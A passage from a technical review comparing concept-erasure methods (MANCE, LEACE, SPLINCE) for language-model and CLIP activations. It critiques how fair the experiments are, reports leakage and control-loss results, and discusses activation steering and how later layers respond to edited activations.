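| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |

The loop has almost no further effect for sycophancy but removes most of the gender information the probe could still detect. Here too, information can remain when a probe scores no better than the majority guess. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, the probe scored 53.9% after LEACE and 60.6% after the covariance correction. The correction is a further projection, which cannot add information, so the probe after LEACE must have missed some that was still there.

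### Comparison with an unconfined edit

Of the 119 settings in the full evaluation, 39 use language models and have one control concept each. The control is answer preference when the erased concept is sycophancy, profession when it is gender, and helpfulness when it is safety. The other 80 settings use CLIP's final image embeddings and 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces, such as smiling or wearing a hat. Avitan and colleagues erased each attribute twice, once with the five least correlated attributes as controls and once with the five most correlated.

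MANCE++ is compared with a version that uses the same preliminary steps and classifier but follows the full gradient. Leakage is the refitted probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the majority class, in percentage points. The averages cover only settings in which at least one round kept the loss in control accuracy within the limit, and the number of these settings is in brackets.

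| Settings | Limit on control loss | Leakage, full gradient | Leakage, MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1 point | 5.7 (20 of 39) | 1.6 (33 of 39) |
| Language models | 3 points | 9.8 (30 of 39) | 0.0 (37 of 39) |
| Language models | 10 points | 9.8 (33 of 39) | 0.0 (39 of 39) |
| Faces, least correlated controls | 3 points | 2.9 (39 of 40) | 0.0 (40 of 40) |
| Faces, least correlated controls | 10 points | 0.4 (40 of 40) | 0.0 (40 of 40) |
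| Faces, most correlated controls | 3 points | 7.4 (20 of 40) | 2.6 (34 of 40) |
| Faces, most correlated controls | 10 points | 4.7 (40 of 40) | 1.7 (40 of 40) |

MANCE++ erased more in every row and usually stayed within the limit more often. Avitan and colleagues attribute this to the confinement, arguing that the two edits differ only in direction. But the full-gradient version also drops the cap on each step. It uses λ = 29.31, the average in MANCE++, for every activation, so the two edits still move activations by different distances. Suppose the cap is 0.1 for two activations whose components along û are 0.02 and 0.5. MANCE moves both by 0.1, with λ equal to 5 and 0.2. Using the average λ of 2.6 for both would move the first by about 0.05 and the second by 1.3. The extra damage could therefore come from a few very long steps. A fairer control would keep the cap and drop only the local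 directions.

They also chose the best round by its scores on the test examples. This favours methods with 60 rounds to choose from over LEACE, which has one. The face test sets contain only 300 images, so a difference of three images changes accuracy on an attribute by one percentage point.

Another result fits the hypothesis poorly. Avitan and colleagues estimated that, at layers 4, 8 and 12, the natural activations locally occupy 34–53 dimensions for the sycophancy data and 365–461 for the gender data. Confinement should help most where the activations occupy few dimensions, but the loop contributed most for gender. This is a reason to doubt that confinement explains the gain for gender, though it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the simpler steps had left almost nothing to remove for sycophancy.

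Some erasures are impossible within the limits, whatever path the edit takes. "Male" and "wearing lipstick" have a correlation of about 0.80 in the face data. If two evenly split yes-or-no labels have that correlation, one predicts the other 90% of the time, so embeddings that still encode lipstick also encode a good deal about sex. With the most correlated controls and a limit of five points, MANCE++ left 37.3 points of leakage for "male", the same as LEACE, but it left none with the least correlated controls.

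### What later layers would do with the edited activations

Avitan and colleagues tested all the edits by probing the edited activations directly. They didn't run the language models' remaining layers, and no layers follow the CLIP embedding, so they didn't test whether confinement helps later layers. They also didn't report how far the edited activations ended up from natural ones, although the algorithm computes the average distance to the nearest natural neighbours in every round.

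Running MANCE inside a network would also be slow. Fitting and applying it took about eight minutes in one language-model setting, compared with four seconds for LEACE, and it must search for neighbours for each new activation. Once fitted, the orthogonal projection in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* is a single matrix multiplication, and it can also follow a LEACE step.

Later layers may correct some unnatural activations. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, inserted several kinds of artificial activations into Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. One kind was drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural activations. Natural activations usually grow in length from layer to layer, but these often shrank. At the best layer for each model, the change in length distinguished them from natural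 activations with a score between 0.965 and 0.997, where 0.5 is chance. Mahalanobis distance uses only the mean and covariance, so its average square is the same for natural activations and these artificial ones. An edited activation can therefore have an ordinary Mahalanobis distance even if later layers respond to it differently than to a natural one.

As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth approached the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction. They measured later layers directly, but the measurement covers only one statistic and doesn't show that the activations are corrected to the right values. They also found that pairs of natural activations tend to lie in separate regions, and that the layers stretch the zone between them. An activation pushed across such a zone might settle into a natural state that belongs to a different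 input. If later layers do repair small departures, confining the edit may matter less than MANCE's hypothesis suggests. A simple way to test this would be to measure growth after MANCE, LEACE and an unconfined edit of the same length.

The best evidence that staying near natural activations helps comes from steering, which moves an activation towards a chosen state instead of removing something. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They found that the average activations for the seven answers form a ring. They then replaced the activation at layer 28 with points along a path from one answer to another, either a curve fitted through the averages or a straight line, and ran the remaining layers.

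The model's answer moved through the days in order when edits followed the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days when they followed the straight line across the inside of the ring. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the predicted probabilities strayed from those the model produces naturally. The total deviation for weekdays was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Across four tasks, the deviation was smaller along the curve by an average factor of 2.8. In a small video model that predicts a car's movement, straight-line edits produced frames in which the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous.

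Removal can also move activations into the interior of a ring, as in the earlier example, so it could have similar effects. But these measurements are of outputs, and only a few layers follow the edit. Unlike steering, removal also often has no natural destination, which is an obstacle for the counterfactual latent loss too.

The same difficulty affects repairs made after an edit. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) adds noise to a steered activation, then removes the noise with a model trained on natural activations. In Llama 8B, this gave a better trade-off between the strength of the steered concept and the fluency of the text. After an edit that removes a direction, a model trained only on natural activations might restore the removed property along with whatever else the edit disturbed.

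### Preserving a chosen task instead

MANCE doesn't specify which other concepts to protect. The oblique projection in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* protects one task chosen in advance. The paper calls the method SPLICE, but later work such as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) calls it SPLINCE. If P is the projection matrix, and c and t are the vectors of covariances between the activations and the concept and task labels, it requires

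Pc = 0 and Pt = t

Among the maps that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE chooses the one that moves the activations least. LEACE imposes only the first.

Suppose that after whitening, c points along (1, 0) and t along (0.6, 0.8). LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero, which turns t into (0, 0.8). SPLINCE sets the first coordinate to 0.75 times the second, which leaves t unchanged. But it also turns the activation (0, 2) into (1.5, 2), raising its Mahalanobis distance from 2 to 2.5. LEACE cannot raise this distance on its fitting data. SPLINCE can therefore protect the task by moving some activations further from the centre of the natural distribution, which is nearly the opposite of MANCE's approach.

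The difference between LEACE and SPLINCE matters mainly when the later layers are frozen. A final linear classifier retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either edit. Even with a frozen classifier, SPLINCE may improve little on LEACE. On biographies with 28 professions, a BERT classifier was 81.1% accurate after either edit. When the concept and task are closely linked, LEACE removes more of the task information that SPLINCE preserves. In data where gender matched the label "professor" 90% of the time, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of t.

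A test on Llama models used prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" to measure what influences whether the next word is "he" or "she". The aim was to remove stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". The table shows how many times larger the odds of "he" become when the factual score for maleness rises by one unit.

| Model and layers edited | Unedited | LEACE | SPLINCE |
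|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, last layer | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, last layer | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, last layer | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, last nine layers | 15.7 | 26.1 | 78.2 |

Both edits reduced the effect of stereotypes on the odds from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means no influence. SPLINCE always left the model relying more on factual gender than LEACE did. However, preserving a covariance did not keep the model's behaviour the same, since after edits to nine layers factual gender had five times its original effect on the odds. Perhaps each edit stretches the activations a little and the later layers compound the effect.

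SPLINCE also works less well in earlier layers. When the edit covered more layers of Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell on a task that matches pronouns to 40 professions, possibly because preserving that many covariances constrains the projection too much. In BERT, SPLINCE and LEACE differed little when applied to one of layers 7 to 10 with the rest frozen. Unlike the experiments on MANCE, these run the later layers, but they measure only task performance.
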